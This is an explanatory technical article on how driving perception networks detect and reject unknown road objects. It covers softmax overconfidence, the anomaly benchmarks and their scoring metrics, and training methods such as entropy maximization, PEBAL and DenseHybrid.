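# Rejecting unknown objects in driving scene segmentation and detection

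## What a perception system does with an object it was never taught

Unknown-object rejection is the ability of a vehicle's perception software to report that an object fits none of the categories it learned in training. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use neural networks to find the road, other vehicles, people and signs in camera images and laser scans. The networks learn from examples that people have labelled using a fixed list of classes, often about twenty. Roads also have lost cargo, animals, furniture and scrap on them, which may not be on the list. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

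A known class is a category the network learned to recognise, such as car or road. An unknown object fits none of these classes. A *closed-set* network can output only known classes, and standard segmentation networks are closed-set.

### One mattress, three systems

*VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a mattress that has fallen from a truck. Suppose the mattress lies across one lane of a motorway, and a car with cameras and a laser scanner approaches. The car's perception stack is the chain of sensors and software that sends a description of the car's surroundings to the planner, which chooses a path and a speed. The stack may include three kinds of network.

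A *semantic segmentation* network assigns a class to every pixel in the camera image. For each pixel, it computes one score per class and keeps the class with the highest score. No score stands for "none of these", so the network labels an object it was never taught, such as a mattress, as road, car, wall or a patchwork of several classes.

A *box detector* returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes the steps for one such detector, Fast R-CNN. A separate algorithm first proposes regions of the image that may hold an object. The detector gives each region one score per class and discards regions whose scores fall below a threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the best. If the mattress looks enough like a car, the detector lists it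 as a car. If it looks like nothing the detector knows, it gets no box, and the output is the same as for an empty lane.

A *LiDAR* scanner measures distance with laser pulses and returns a *point cloud*, the set of three-dimensional positions where the pulses hit something. A LiDAR segmentation network labels each point much as the camera network labels each pixel. In *DriveOSS*, a dataset by Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), a closed-set network must assign the mattress's points to one of 19 classes, which range from car and person to tree trunk and traffic sign. The points stay in the data whatever label they get, so other software can still use them as evidence that something stands above the road. However, there may not be many points. Objects in the STU recordings returned fewer than 50 on average, and the count falls with distance. Nekrasov and colleagues found that their LiDAR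 networks tended to label these objects as known classes with high confidence.

### Cityscapes and its 19 classes

Most camera networks in this field are trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, mainly in Germany. Cordts and colleagues had annotators outline everything in 5,000 images, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and added coarser labels for another 20,000. They split the 5,000 into 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images.

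The annotators worked with 30 classes. The benchmark dropped the rare ones, among them caravan, trailer, guard rail, bridge and tunnel, and kept 19:

- road and sidewalk
- building, wall and fence
- pole, traffic light and traffic sign
- vegetation, terrain and sky
- person and rider
- car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle

The list has no class for animals or loose objects. The rider class includes people on horses, but the horse has no class.

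Annotators marked unclear pixels as *void*, and the benchmark leaves void pixels out of both training and scoring. Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues note in *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* that void also includes everything that fits none of the 19 classes, such as street lights and the backs of traffic signs. A network trained in the standard way therefore sees these objects in its training images but is not corrected, whatever it labels them, so it does not learn from void pixels to answer "unknown".

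### Logits, softmax and false confidence

A network's confidence is an unreliable warning sign because it often does not fall when an object is unfamiliar. This is partly due to how confidence is calculated.

The raw score a network gives a class is a *logit*. It can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. For class k with logit z_k,

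p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take a network with three classes and two pixels, with invented numbers:

| Pixel | Logit: road | Logit: car | Logit: person | Probability: road | Probability: car | Probability: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asphalt | 8 | 2 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mattress | 1 | −2 | −3 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The mattress pixel's highest logit is 1, for road, compared with 8 for asphalt, and its other two logits are negative. Softmax still gives road a probability of 93.6%, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Road's logit is 3 higher than car's, and e³ is about 20, so road gets about 20 times the probability of car. Adding 7 to all three logits would raise road's to 8, the same as for asphalt, without changing the probabilities. The low logits are evidence that the pixel doesn't closely resemble any of the three classes,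 but softmax removes that evidence.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes the softmax output as a probability distribution over the class labels at each pixel. The 93.6% is therefore the probability that the pixel is road, assuming it belongs to one of the three classes, and the mattress belongs to none of them. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the output can show uncertainty only as a more even spread across the classes. With 19 classes, the highest probability reaches its minimum of 1/19, or about 5%, only when all the logits are equal. Training on labelled pixels never rewards such a tie, because it favours a high probability for a single class.

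### Road, background or the nearest known class

The mattress can go wrong in three ways, and they are not equally dangerous.

The worst mistake a perception system can make with an unknown object is to label it as road, because the planner then treats the lane as free and keeps its speed. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) measured this error while building the vision system for *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*. They trained two common segmentation networks, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer-B0, on Cityscapes and ran them on 1,111 images with real obstacles on the road. With the classes merged into traversable, non-traversable and background, the networks labeled 60% and 69% of the obstacle pixels as traversable. With 19 classes, the range was 63% to 77%. Softmax confidence stayed high on the obstacles that the networks missed. To reach a 95% true-positive rate, the team had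 to set the confidence threshold for both networks to the maximum of 1.0, which left no room to tune it. They trained on only 200 of the 2,975 training images, so the figures probably overstate the error of a fully trained network.

Zhang and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They trained four conventional segmentation networks on simulated scenes with labels for how suitable each region is to drive on. On real photographs of unfamiliar objects, those networks and the team's own model marked between 97.8% and 99.4% of the object pixels as non-drivable. The two studies used different training labels, but their objects also differed in size. The photographs come from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021). Based on the benchmark's figures, the average object in that set covers about 4% of the image, compared with about 0.08% in the obstacle images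 that Jenelten's team used. A low object far down the lane is much easier to miss than a cow that fills part of the frame, and the mattress is still low and distant when the car has time to brake.

Detectors typically mistake an unknown object for background. Background covers every image region that training did not mark as an object, and a detector can learn to include unfamiliar objects in it. The planner then gets no box to track or steer around. A planner that only avoids listed objects drives on, while one that also requires positive evidence of free road may slow down if the segmentation network or the LiDAR does not show the road as free. Segmentation networks make a related mistake when they label an object as scenery, such as vegetation or wall. The region is then at least marked as somewhere the car should not go, but nothing tells the planner that the object might move.

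The third answer, the nearest known class, is often the least harmful. A mattress labelled as a car is still an obstacle, and the planner will brake or change lanes. But it may also wait for the mattress to drive off. Labelling a deer as a pole is worse, because the planner may not allow for the deer moving. A wrong label also misrepresents how serious a collision would be. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, networks ranked each region by the seriousness of contact with it, with people and animals at the top. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs, Mask2Former, one of the strongest conventional networks on familiar scenes, marked nearly all the objects as non-drivable but gave the right rank to only 20% of the pixels in the top group.

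The planner may need more information than a correct "unknown" label. Gasperini and colleagues illustrate this with sheep on a road and a network that never learned sheep. If the network ignores them, the car drives on. If it flags them all as a single unknown region, the planner can safely slow down or stop, but it cannot tell whether anything in the region is moving. If the network separates the animals, the planner can track each one, estimate where it is heading and find a safe path. The example is a diagram of the reasoning, not a driving test result, but it explains why some methods try to separate out whole objects instead of only flagging suspicious pixels.

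### Unusual objects and changed conditions

An object can look unfamiliar and still belong to a known class. Chan and colleagues count an object as an anomaly only if it fits no class definition in the training data, so a car in a novel colour should still be classified as a car. They admit that the line between cars, vans and rickshaws is fuzzy. The terminology is also inconsistent. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for an unusual member of a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, and call objects from unknown categories "out-of-distribution". Chan's, Nekrasov's and Yan's teams all use "anomaly" for the unknown object.

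Snow, darkness or a new camera changes how everything looks without adding any new category. A snow-covered road is still road, but Cityscapes contains no examples because its makers deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Even mild changes can affect a network's score. Cordts and colleagues found that a network scored 3.8 percentage points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, which they attributed to softer light under autumn clouds. Chan and colleagues collected 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but kept them out of their main experiments because they differed too much from the training data. Sensors also differ between datasets. The STU vehicle carried a scanner with 128 laser beams, while the older dataset that supplied much of its training data used one with 64, so the team recorded extra sequences without unknown objects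 to narrow the gap.

In DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues tested six LiDAR or LiDAR-and-camera networks on ordinary validation scenes and on scenes that also contain unknown objects. They measured performance on known classes only and left the unknown objects out of the score. All six networks did worse on the scenes with unknown objects, losing 4 to 20 points in mean intersection over union, a measure of how well predicted and true regions overlap. The best network fell from 58% to 41%. Both sets of scenes include clear weather, night, cloud, rain and snow, so weather alone cannot account for the drop. The routes do not overlap, however, so differences between them may have contributed.

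A rejection score that rises with anything unfamiliar will rise for a mattress, but it may also rise for fresh snow, wet asphalt at night or a street in a new town. A planner that brakes whenever the score rises could therefore brake too often to be useful.

### From lost cargo to learned rejection

The first systems for this task did not use object classes. They used stereo cameras, which measure depth from the difference between two views, to look for anything that rose above a road they assumed to be flat. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) dropped the flat-road assumption. Its method fitted two surfaces to each small patch of the image, one tilted like a road and one upright like an obstacle, and compared how well each matched the left and right images together. If the upright surface matched better by more than a set margin, the method labelled the patch an obstacle.

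The method found objects 5 cm high at a distance of 20 metres, which a car at 120 km/h covers in 0.6 seconds. It missed a length of square timber because the timber lay too low. At an average of three false detections per frame, it detected only about 40% of the obstacle area when large and small objects counted equally. The team released its recordings, 2,104 annotated frames with 37 types of obstacle, and these became a standard test for later learned methods. The team noted that common machine learning was difficult to apply directly because the objects were by definition of unknown type. Two members, Sebastian Ramos and Uwe Franke, had also worked on Cityscapes, published the same year.

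Within months, *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) combined the stereo method with a neural network that detected generic small obstacles. Later work aimed to make the closed-set networks themselves reject unknown objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces one line of this work. Researchers first distrusted any pixel whose highest softmax probability was low, then moved to the logits, which keep information that softmax discards. Neither approach required retraining. Another group of methods retrains the network with stand-in unknown objects, a technique called outlier exposure, so that it learns to score them differently from the road around them.

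## Deciding what counts as unknown and measuring its detection

Testing any of these methods requires images with the correct answers marked, and whoever marks them must decide what the network should flag. One option is to flag every object outside the training classes, wherever it is. The other is to flag anything on the road that is not road, whatever its class.

The two definitions can classify the same object differently. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree that blocks the road. The tree is an obstacle only because of where it lies. It belongs to the known class vegetation, so a network that labels it correctly should not flag it as unknown. A tent on the grass beside the road fits no Cityscapes class, but the car can drive past it. The first definition tests whether a network can identify objects outside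 its training classes, and the second tests whether it can determine that the lane is clear.

### RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21

Chan and colleagues built a separate dataset for each definition in SegmentMeIfYouCan. They included the obstacle task partly because it avoids the fuzzy borders between classes. A rickshaw in the lane is an obstacle whether or not it counts as a car.

RoadAnomaly21 has 100 test photographs from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of unknown object. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, list elephants, tractors, tents and a piano among them. The objects can appear anywhere in the picture, even in the sky. RoadObstacle21 has 327 test images from Switzerland and Germany, with 31 types of object on the road ahead. The roads include gravel, brick, cracked asphalt and wet surfaces.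 Annotators gave every pixel one of three labels:

| Label | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| To be flagged | Objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes | Any object surrounded by drivable road |
| Not to be flagged | Everything that fits a Cityscapes class | Drivable road, including patches that look unusual |
| Void (not scored) | Ambiguous regions and minor unknown things, such as street lights or distant mountains | Everything outside the road |

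Chan, Lis and colleagues, who present the benchmark in *Segment Me If You Can*, illustrate this with a horse-drawn carriage. The carriage and its horses are the anomaly. The parasols and a chair in the background also fit no Cityscapes class, but the annotators marked them void, along with the gaps in the carriage where the street shows through.

The obstacle definition covers known classes too, but RoadObstacle21 includes only objects outside the Cityscapes classes, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. It therefore can't be used to test whether a method would detect a child or a bicycle in the lane.

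The void rule also makes the obstacle task easier than real driving. About 61% of the pixels in RoadObstacle21 are void, so a method can flag every house front without lowering its score. Shoeb and colleagues object that a vehicle usually needs another network to find the outline of the road. If that network leaves an obstacle out of the road region, a method that searches only that region will miss it.

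### Other test sets and their faults

Researchers have put unknown objects into test images in several ways, each with its own weakness.

| Test set | Source of the unknown objects | Test images | Object types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, without known classes | Placed on real roads | 1,043 | 7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | The same recordings, with new labels | 275 | 7 in the validation images |
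| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into Cityscapes images | 1,000 | Up to 12 |
| StreetHazards | Inserted in a driving simulator | 1,500 | 250 individual objects |
| BDD-Anomaly | Known classes held out of training | 810 | 3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | 26 |
| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on real roads | 327 | 31 |

**Lost and Found** has many frames but little variety. Pinggera and colleagues annotated every tenth frame of 112 video sequences, so some images are nearly identical. They counted 37 obstacle types, while Bogdoll and colleagues count 42 and Chan and colleagues only 9, presumably because they group the objects differently. The dataset also includes children and bicycles as obstacles, which suited its original purpose of finding anything a car might hit. This became a problem when others used the recordings to test networks trained on Cityscapes, which has classes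 for both. A network that correctly recognised a child as a person would lose points for not flagging an unknown object. Chan and colleagues removed these images, leaving the 1,043 in the table.

Fishyscapes was the first public benchmark for detecting unknown objects in urban driving. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) removed the children and bicycles from the Lost and Found dataset. They also labelled the rest of each scene, because the original labels covered only the obstacles and, roughly, the road. As a result, methods also lose points for false alarms on buildings and parked cars.

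For Fishyscapes Static, the team cut animals, furniture, boats and other objects out of Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, and pasted them into Cityscapes images. This gives exact labels with little effort, but a network may learn to detect the pasting instead of the object. Results on a third set, Fishyscapes Web, offer some evidence of this. Between its March and June 2019 editions, the team blended the objects in more carefully, with motion blur, depth blur and glow. The best method on the March edition fell from 78.9% to 41.9% on the benchmark's main score. The objects changed too, but another method improved from 52.9% to 56.8%, so the June edition was not harder for every method. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because outlier exposure often trains networks on pasted objects, so the test would resemble the training.

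**StreetHazards** renders the object and the street together in the CARLA driving simulator, so lighting and edges match the scene and there are no visible paste marks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). It has 5,125 training and 1,031 validation images without anomalies, and the training, validation and test images come from different simulated towns. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021) describes the placement of objects as an attempt at plausible road scenarios, but Bogdoll and colleagues found that most of the objects are not where they would matter to a driver.

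**BDD-Anomaly**, from the same team, uses real American street images. The team removed all images with motorcycles, trains or bicycles from the training and validation data and treated those three classes as unknown. The test works only for a network trained on the reduced data, because all three are Cityscapes classes. Chan and colleagues did not use it for that reason, and they also found labelling mistakes. Held-out classes may also resemble the ones that remain, as a train resembles a bus. A later dataset, Vistas-NP, holds out all classes of people instead to avoid such similarities.

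If the test objects are public, a team can also train a network to recognise those particular objects. Blum and colleagues point out that its score would look the same as that of a network with a general ability to reject unknown objects. They therefore kept most of their test images secret and ran the submitted programs themselves. Chan and colleagues publish their test images but not the labels.

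### Scoring pixels

Most methods output an anomaly score for each pixel, and a threshold δ turns the scores into a yes or no. *Precision* is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to unknown objects. *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of unknown pixels that the method flags:

precision(δ) = unknown pixels flagged / all pixels flagged

recall(δ) = unknown pixels flagged / all unknown pixels

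A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the *AuPRC*, which many papers call average precision or AP:

AuPRC = ∫ precision d(recall)

A perfect method has an AuPRC of 100%. Blum and colleagues note that a method that assigns scores at random gets an AuPRC equal to the share of unknown pixels in the data. That share is about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. An AuPRC of 15% is therefore close to the random score on the first dataset and about 50 times the random score on the second.

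*FPR95* measures the false alarms at a demanding setting. The tester lowers the threshold until recall reaches 95%, then counts how many of the other pixels the method flags:

FPR95 = known pixels flagged / all known pixels, at the δ where recall is 95%

For RoadObstacle21, "known pixels" means road pixels, and both scores ignore void pixels. A method can do well on one score and very badly on the other. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, a method called LR has an AuPRC of 83.7% on Lost and Found but an FPR95 of 100%. LR scores only the regions that a separate segmentation model outlines. If that model misses more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, LR can reach 95% recall only by flagging the whole road, which probably explains the 100% FPR95.

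### Why a 1% false positive rate is high

Unknown objects cover so little of most images that a small error rate on the road produces more false pixels than true ones. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area and the rest of the road covers 39.08%. Out of 100,000 pixels, that makes 120 obstacle pixels and 39,080 road pixels. At 95% recall, a method finds 114 of the 120. Its precision then depends on the false positive rate:

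| False positive rate | Road pixels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,954 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 391 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 39 | 74% |
| 0.015% | 6 | 95% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, more than three in four flagged pixels are ordinary road. In a full image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 8,100 false pixels, roughly four times the area of an average obstacle in the dataset. On RoadAnomaly21, where unknown objects fill 13.83% of the image area, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 94%. FPR95 is therefore a poor guide to precision unless the share of unknown pixels is also known.

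Precision would be even lower on an actual drive, because the test images were chosen to contain unknown objects and most stretches of road have none. If only one frame in 1,000 contained an obstacle, precision at a 1% false positive rate would fall from 23% to about 0.03%.

None of these figures measures how the false pixels are arranged. Eight thousand of them might form thin lines along road markings, which software can filter out, or a solid patch in the middle of the lane, which could make the car brake.

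### Scoring objects

Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. If a test set has one object of 10,000 pixels and nine of 50 pixels each, a method that finds only the large one flags 10,000 of the 10,450 unknown pixels. Its recall is 95.7%, although it misses nine of the ten objects. Object sizes vary even more in real test sets. In RoadAnomaly21, they range from 122 to 883,319 pixels. Pinggera and colleagues noticed this bias in 2016 and added a score that gave each obstacle equal weight.

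Chan and colleagues do this with *components*. A component is a connected patch of pixels with the same label, and usually corresponds to one object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that a predicted patch and a true one share, divided by the number in either. IoU penalises a method for covering two neighbouring objects with one patch. The adjusted version, *sIoU*, largely removes that penalty. For a true component k,

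sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Here P is the combined area of all predicted patches that touch k, A is the area of all the other true components, and the bars denote the number of pixels in an area. The backslash removes A from the union, so pixels correctly placed on a neighbouring object do not count against k.

Suppose the mattress from the earlier example covers 60 pixels and a box beside it covers 30, with 10 pixels of road in between. A method marks all 100 pixels as one patch. The IoU is 60/100 = 60% for the mattress and 30/100 = 30% for the box. sIoU excludes the box's 30 pixels from the mattress's union, which gives 60/70 = 86%, and the mattress's 60 pixels from the box's union, which gives 30/40 = 75%. If an object needs more than 50% to count as found, the box is found only under sIoU.

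Chan and colleagues justify the adjustment by arguing that knowing which regions are blocked matters more for driving than knowing how many objects block them. That holds for a mattress and a box, but it is less convincing for the flock of sheep described by Gasperini and colleagues. The planner has to track each sheep, and one patch over the whole flock can still get a high sIoU.

False alarms need a separate measure, since they may not touch any true object. For each predicted patch, the benchmark computes the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of its pixels that lie on true components. The patch over the mattress and box has a PPV of 90%. With a cut-off τ, a true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above τ and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. The *component F1* combines the three counts:

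F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark reports the average over 11 cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. The results can differ greatly from the pixel scores. Maximized entropy, the strongest method in the benchmark's first round, had an AuPRC of 85% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. At a cut-off of 0.5, however, it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms, for an F1 of 56%. Some of the missed obstacles were partly detected, but Chan and colleagues also found that methods often did not detect a single pixel of small objects.

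### Thresholds and filters set with the test labels

Counting components requires a threshold. By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan's evaluation software tries all thresholds and keeps the one with the highest pixel F1 on the test labels, where F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). Developers of a real vehicle can't do this, because they have no labels for the objects it will meet. Shoeb and colleagues add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and that picking the best one hides this weakness. FPR95 also relies on the test labels to find the threshold that gives 95% recall. AuPRC avoids choosing a threshold by covering all of them, although a vehicle has to run at a single threshold.

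The default procedure also deletes predicted patches smaller than 500 pixels for RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels for RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues say they based these limits on the smallest true components, but they count 122 and 18 pixels in those components, respectively, so the filter would delete even a perfect detection of them.

Removing the filter raises maximized entropy's false alarms on RoadObstacle21 from 158 to 758 at the same cut-off and lowers its average F1 from 54% to 30%. Shoeb and colleagues criticise the filter because it discards small hazards, which segmentation should be good at finding, and does not penalise methods that scatter small errors over the road. Both the filter and the default threshold are optional, and teams may submit their own finished masks.

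### Scoring known and unknown classes together

A method that flags too much also damages the ordinary segmentation, because every car pixel it declares unknown is no longer labelled as car. Benchmarks with only "anomaly" and "not anomaly" labels can't measure this. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, proposed *open-IoU* to do so. They set the threshold at 95% recall, replace the class of every flagged pixel with "unknown", and compute the IoU of each known class k on the result:

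open-IoU_k = TP_k / (TP_k + FP_k + FN_k)

TP_k counts pixels of class k with the correct label. FN_k counts pixels of class k that got any other label, including "unknown". FP_k counts pixels wrongly labelled k, including pixels of unknown objects that the method failed to flag. Open-mIoU, the final score, averages IoU over the known classes only, so a perfect anomaly detector would leave the ordinary segmentation score unchanged.

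If a network labels 90 of 100 car pixels correctly and the other 10 as road, with no other errors, its IoU for car is 90%. If the rejection step then flags 20 of the 90 correct pixels as unknown and misses 15 pixels of a mattress that the network has labelled as car, the open-IoU for car is 70 / (70 + 15 + 30), or 61%.

Open-mIoU needs images with labels for both the known classes and the unknown objects, which only StreetHazards provided in 2022. Grcić and colleagues chose the threshold on one of its two test towns and measured the result on the other, then swapped them. Their method reached 63.0% on ordinary mIoU, compared with 65.0% for the network before they adapted it, which suggests that adding rejection only slightly reduces accuracy on known classes. Its open-mIoU was only 45.8%, though this was the best in their comparison. Much of the drop probably comes from false alarms, since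 at 95% recall the method also flagged 13% of the known pixels as unknown.

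## Scoring each pixel of a segmentation network

The anomaly score that takes the least computation uses numbers that a trained segmentation network already computes for every pixel. More accurate methods train on examples of unknown objects or compare each pixel's features with those of the known classes.

### Scores from a trained network

Four common scores use only the logits z_k or the softmax probabilities p_k. With the signs set so that a higher score means a more suspicious pixel, they are:

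- maximum softmax: 1 − max_k p_k
- entropy: −Σ_k p_k log p_k
- maximum logit: −max_k z_k
- energy: −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log q when all q classes are equally likely, so papers often divide it by log q. The sum in the energy formula is the softmax denominator, so energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

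The table shows all four scores for the asphalt and mattress pixels from the earlier example and for two more invented pixels. One lies on the edge of a parked car, where road and car fit equally well. The other is part of a cardboard box that fits all three classes equally badly.

| Pixel | Logits: road, car, person | Maximum softmax | Entropy / log 3 | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
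| Asphalt | 8, 2, 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 | −8 | −8.0 |
| Edge of a car | 6, 6, 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | −6 | −6.7 |
| Mattress | 1, −2, −3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | −1 | −1.1 |
| Cardboard box | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.8 | −1.9 |

Maximum softmax and entropy both rank the edge of the car as more suspicious than the mattress, so any threshold low enough to flag the mattress also flags the car. With maximum logit or energy, a threshold of −4 flags both unknown objects and neither known one. These two scores rank the two unknown objects differently. The box's highest logit is lower than the mattress's, so maximum logit ranks the box as more suspicious, but its three equal logits add up to a larger sum, so energy ranks it as less suspicious.

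Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) make the same point in general terms in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*. Uncertainty is high near the decision boundary between two classes, but an unknown object may not lie near a boundary, and a pixel near one may just be a hard example of a known class.

*Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features instead, the list of numbers f that a late layer computes for each pixel. From the training pixels, the developer calculates the mean feature μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

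d = min_k √((f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k))

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the pixel's value and the class mean. If road pixels average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a pixel at 14 has a distance of 2. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the distance would be 8.

Tian and colleagues compared all five scores on one network. Their test sets were Lost and Found, the Fishyscapes validation images from the same recordings, and Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web photographs that preceded RoadAnomaly21. The figures are AuPRC in percent:

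| Score | Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 38.2 | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| Entropy | 50.7 | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| Maximum logit | 65.5 | 14.6 | 19.0 |
| Energy | 66.4 | 16.1 | 19.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.6 | 56.6 | 14.4 |

Energy and maximum logit beat the two softmax scores on every set, as expected from the example with invented pixels. All four scores perform much worse on Fishyscapes, which also counts false alarms outside the road. Many of these false alarms lie along the borders between classes, and some methods correct them afterwards. Mahalanobis distance is by far the best score on Fishyscapes and the worst on Road Anomaly, whose scenes look least like Cityscapes.

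The 2021 SegmentMeIfYouCan results were similarly poor. Maximum softmax reached an AuPRC of 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, about twice the random score, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21. Mahalanobis distance reached 20.0% and 20.9%. Chan and colleagues concluded that scores designed for classifying whole images do not carry over well to segmentation, and that any score based on Cityscapes statistics does worse when the scenes change, for example when the road surface is unfamiliar. Averaging several networks did not help either, scoring 17.7% and 1.1%. Maximized entropy, the best method in that round, reached 85.5% and 85.1% after training on stand-in unknown objects.

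### Outlier exposure and maximized entropy

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, designed maximized entropy to make the entropy score more reliable. They left the network's structure alone and trained it a little further, in these steps:

1. Take a network already trained on Cityscapes.
2. Collect stand-ins. The team used COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They removed every photograph that contained a Cityscapes class and every small one, which left 46,751.
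3. In each pass through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, mix in 297 randomly chosen stand-in photographs.
4. On Cityscapes pixels, reward the correct class as before. On stand-in pixels, reward equal probabilities for all classes.
5. After four passes, stop training and flag any pixel whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

Step 4 combines two losses, which training tries to make as small as possible. For a Cityscapes pixel of class y, the loss is the usual −log p_y. For a stand-in pixel with q classes it is

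ℓ_out = −(1/q) Σ_k log p_k

This loss is smallest when every class has probability 1/q, which also maximizes entropy. If the mattress pixel from the table were a stand-in, its loss would be 2.40, above the minimum of log 3, or 1.10, so training would lower the 93.6% probability that the network gives to road. The total loss is (1 − λ) times the average Cityscapes loss plus λ times the average stand-in loss, with λ set to 0.9 for the main network.

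On Lost and Found, the extra training raised the AuPRC of the entropy score from 46% to 76% and cut FPR95 from 35% to 9%. The network was otherwise the same, so the gain comes from this training. Accuracy on the known classes, measured as mean IoU on Cityscapes, fell from 90% to 89%. With a weaker network, mean IoU fell further, from 80% to 76%, and AuPRC rose less, from 36% to 51%.

### PEBAL's abstention class

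Tian and colleagues objected to using whole COCO photographs as stand-ins for unknown objects because these contain almost nothing but "unknown" pixels and have no street around the object. Their method, PEBAL, therefore cuts objects out of COCO photographs and pastes them into Cityscapes images. It also trains only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million parameters, while maximized entropy trains 137 million.

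PEBAL adds an extra class, which lets the network abstain from choosing a known one. For a pixel labelled y, the loss is

−log(p_y + p_abstain / a), where a = energy²

and the energy covers only the known classes. The penalty a makes abstaining expensive for pixels that look familiar. Suppose the network gives a pixel 10% probability for its labelled class and 90% for abstaining. If the pixel has the energy of the asphalt in the table, a is 64 and the loss is 2.17. With the mattress's energy, a is 1.14 and the loss only 0.11. Further terms push the energy of known pixels below −12 and that of pasted objects above −6, and encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies. Once training ends, PEBAL uses the energy as its anomaly score, not the probability of the extra class.

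On Lost and Found, PEBAL raised AuPRC from 66.4% for plain energy to 78.3% and cut FPR95 from 15.7% to 0.8%. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan test images, its AuPRC was only 49.1% for anomalies and 5.0% for obstacles (RoadObstacle21). The obstacle score is lower than that of maximum softmax, which needs no extra training. Results on Lost and Found poorly predicted those on RoadObstacle21 because Lost and Found looks much like Cityscapes, while RoadObstacle21 also has snow and night scenes.

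### DenseHybrid's combined score

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić built DenseHybrid on the idea that two imperfect scores can cover for each other. One comes from a small added output that learns to tell street pixels from pasted stand-ins, and estimates the probability P_out that a pixel is an outlier. It can fail on objects unlike any stand-in. The other is the energy, which they interpret as a measure of how unlikely the image patch is under the training data. It can fail because models of this kind sometimes rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones. DenseHybrid adds the two:

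score = log P_out + energy

Suppose the added output gives the mattress a P_out of only 20%, because no stand-in resembled it, and the edge of the car 5%. The mattress then scores −2.7 and the edge of the car −9.7, so the mattress's energy still makes it stand out.

Grcić and colleagues tested the parts separately on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. The added output alone reached 42.9% AuPRC, the energy part 60.5% and the combination 63.8%. The gap between the last two is about as large as the variation between checkpoints of the same model, so most of the benefit on these images came from the energy part. On Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted in, the combination led more clearly, by 60.0% to 54.2%.

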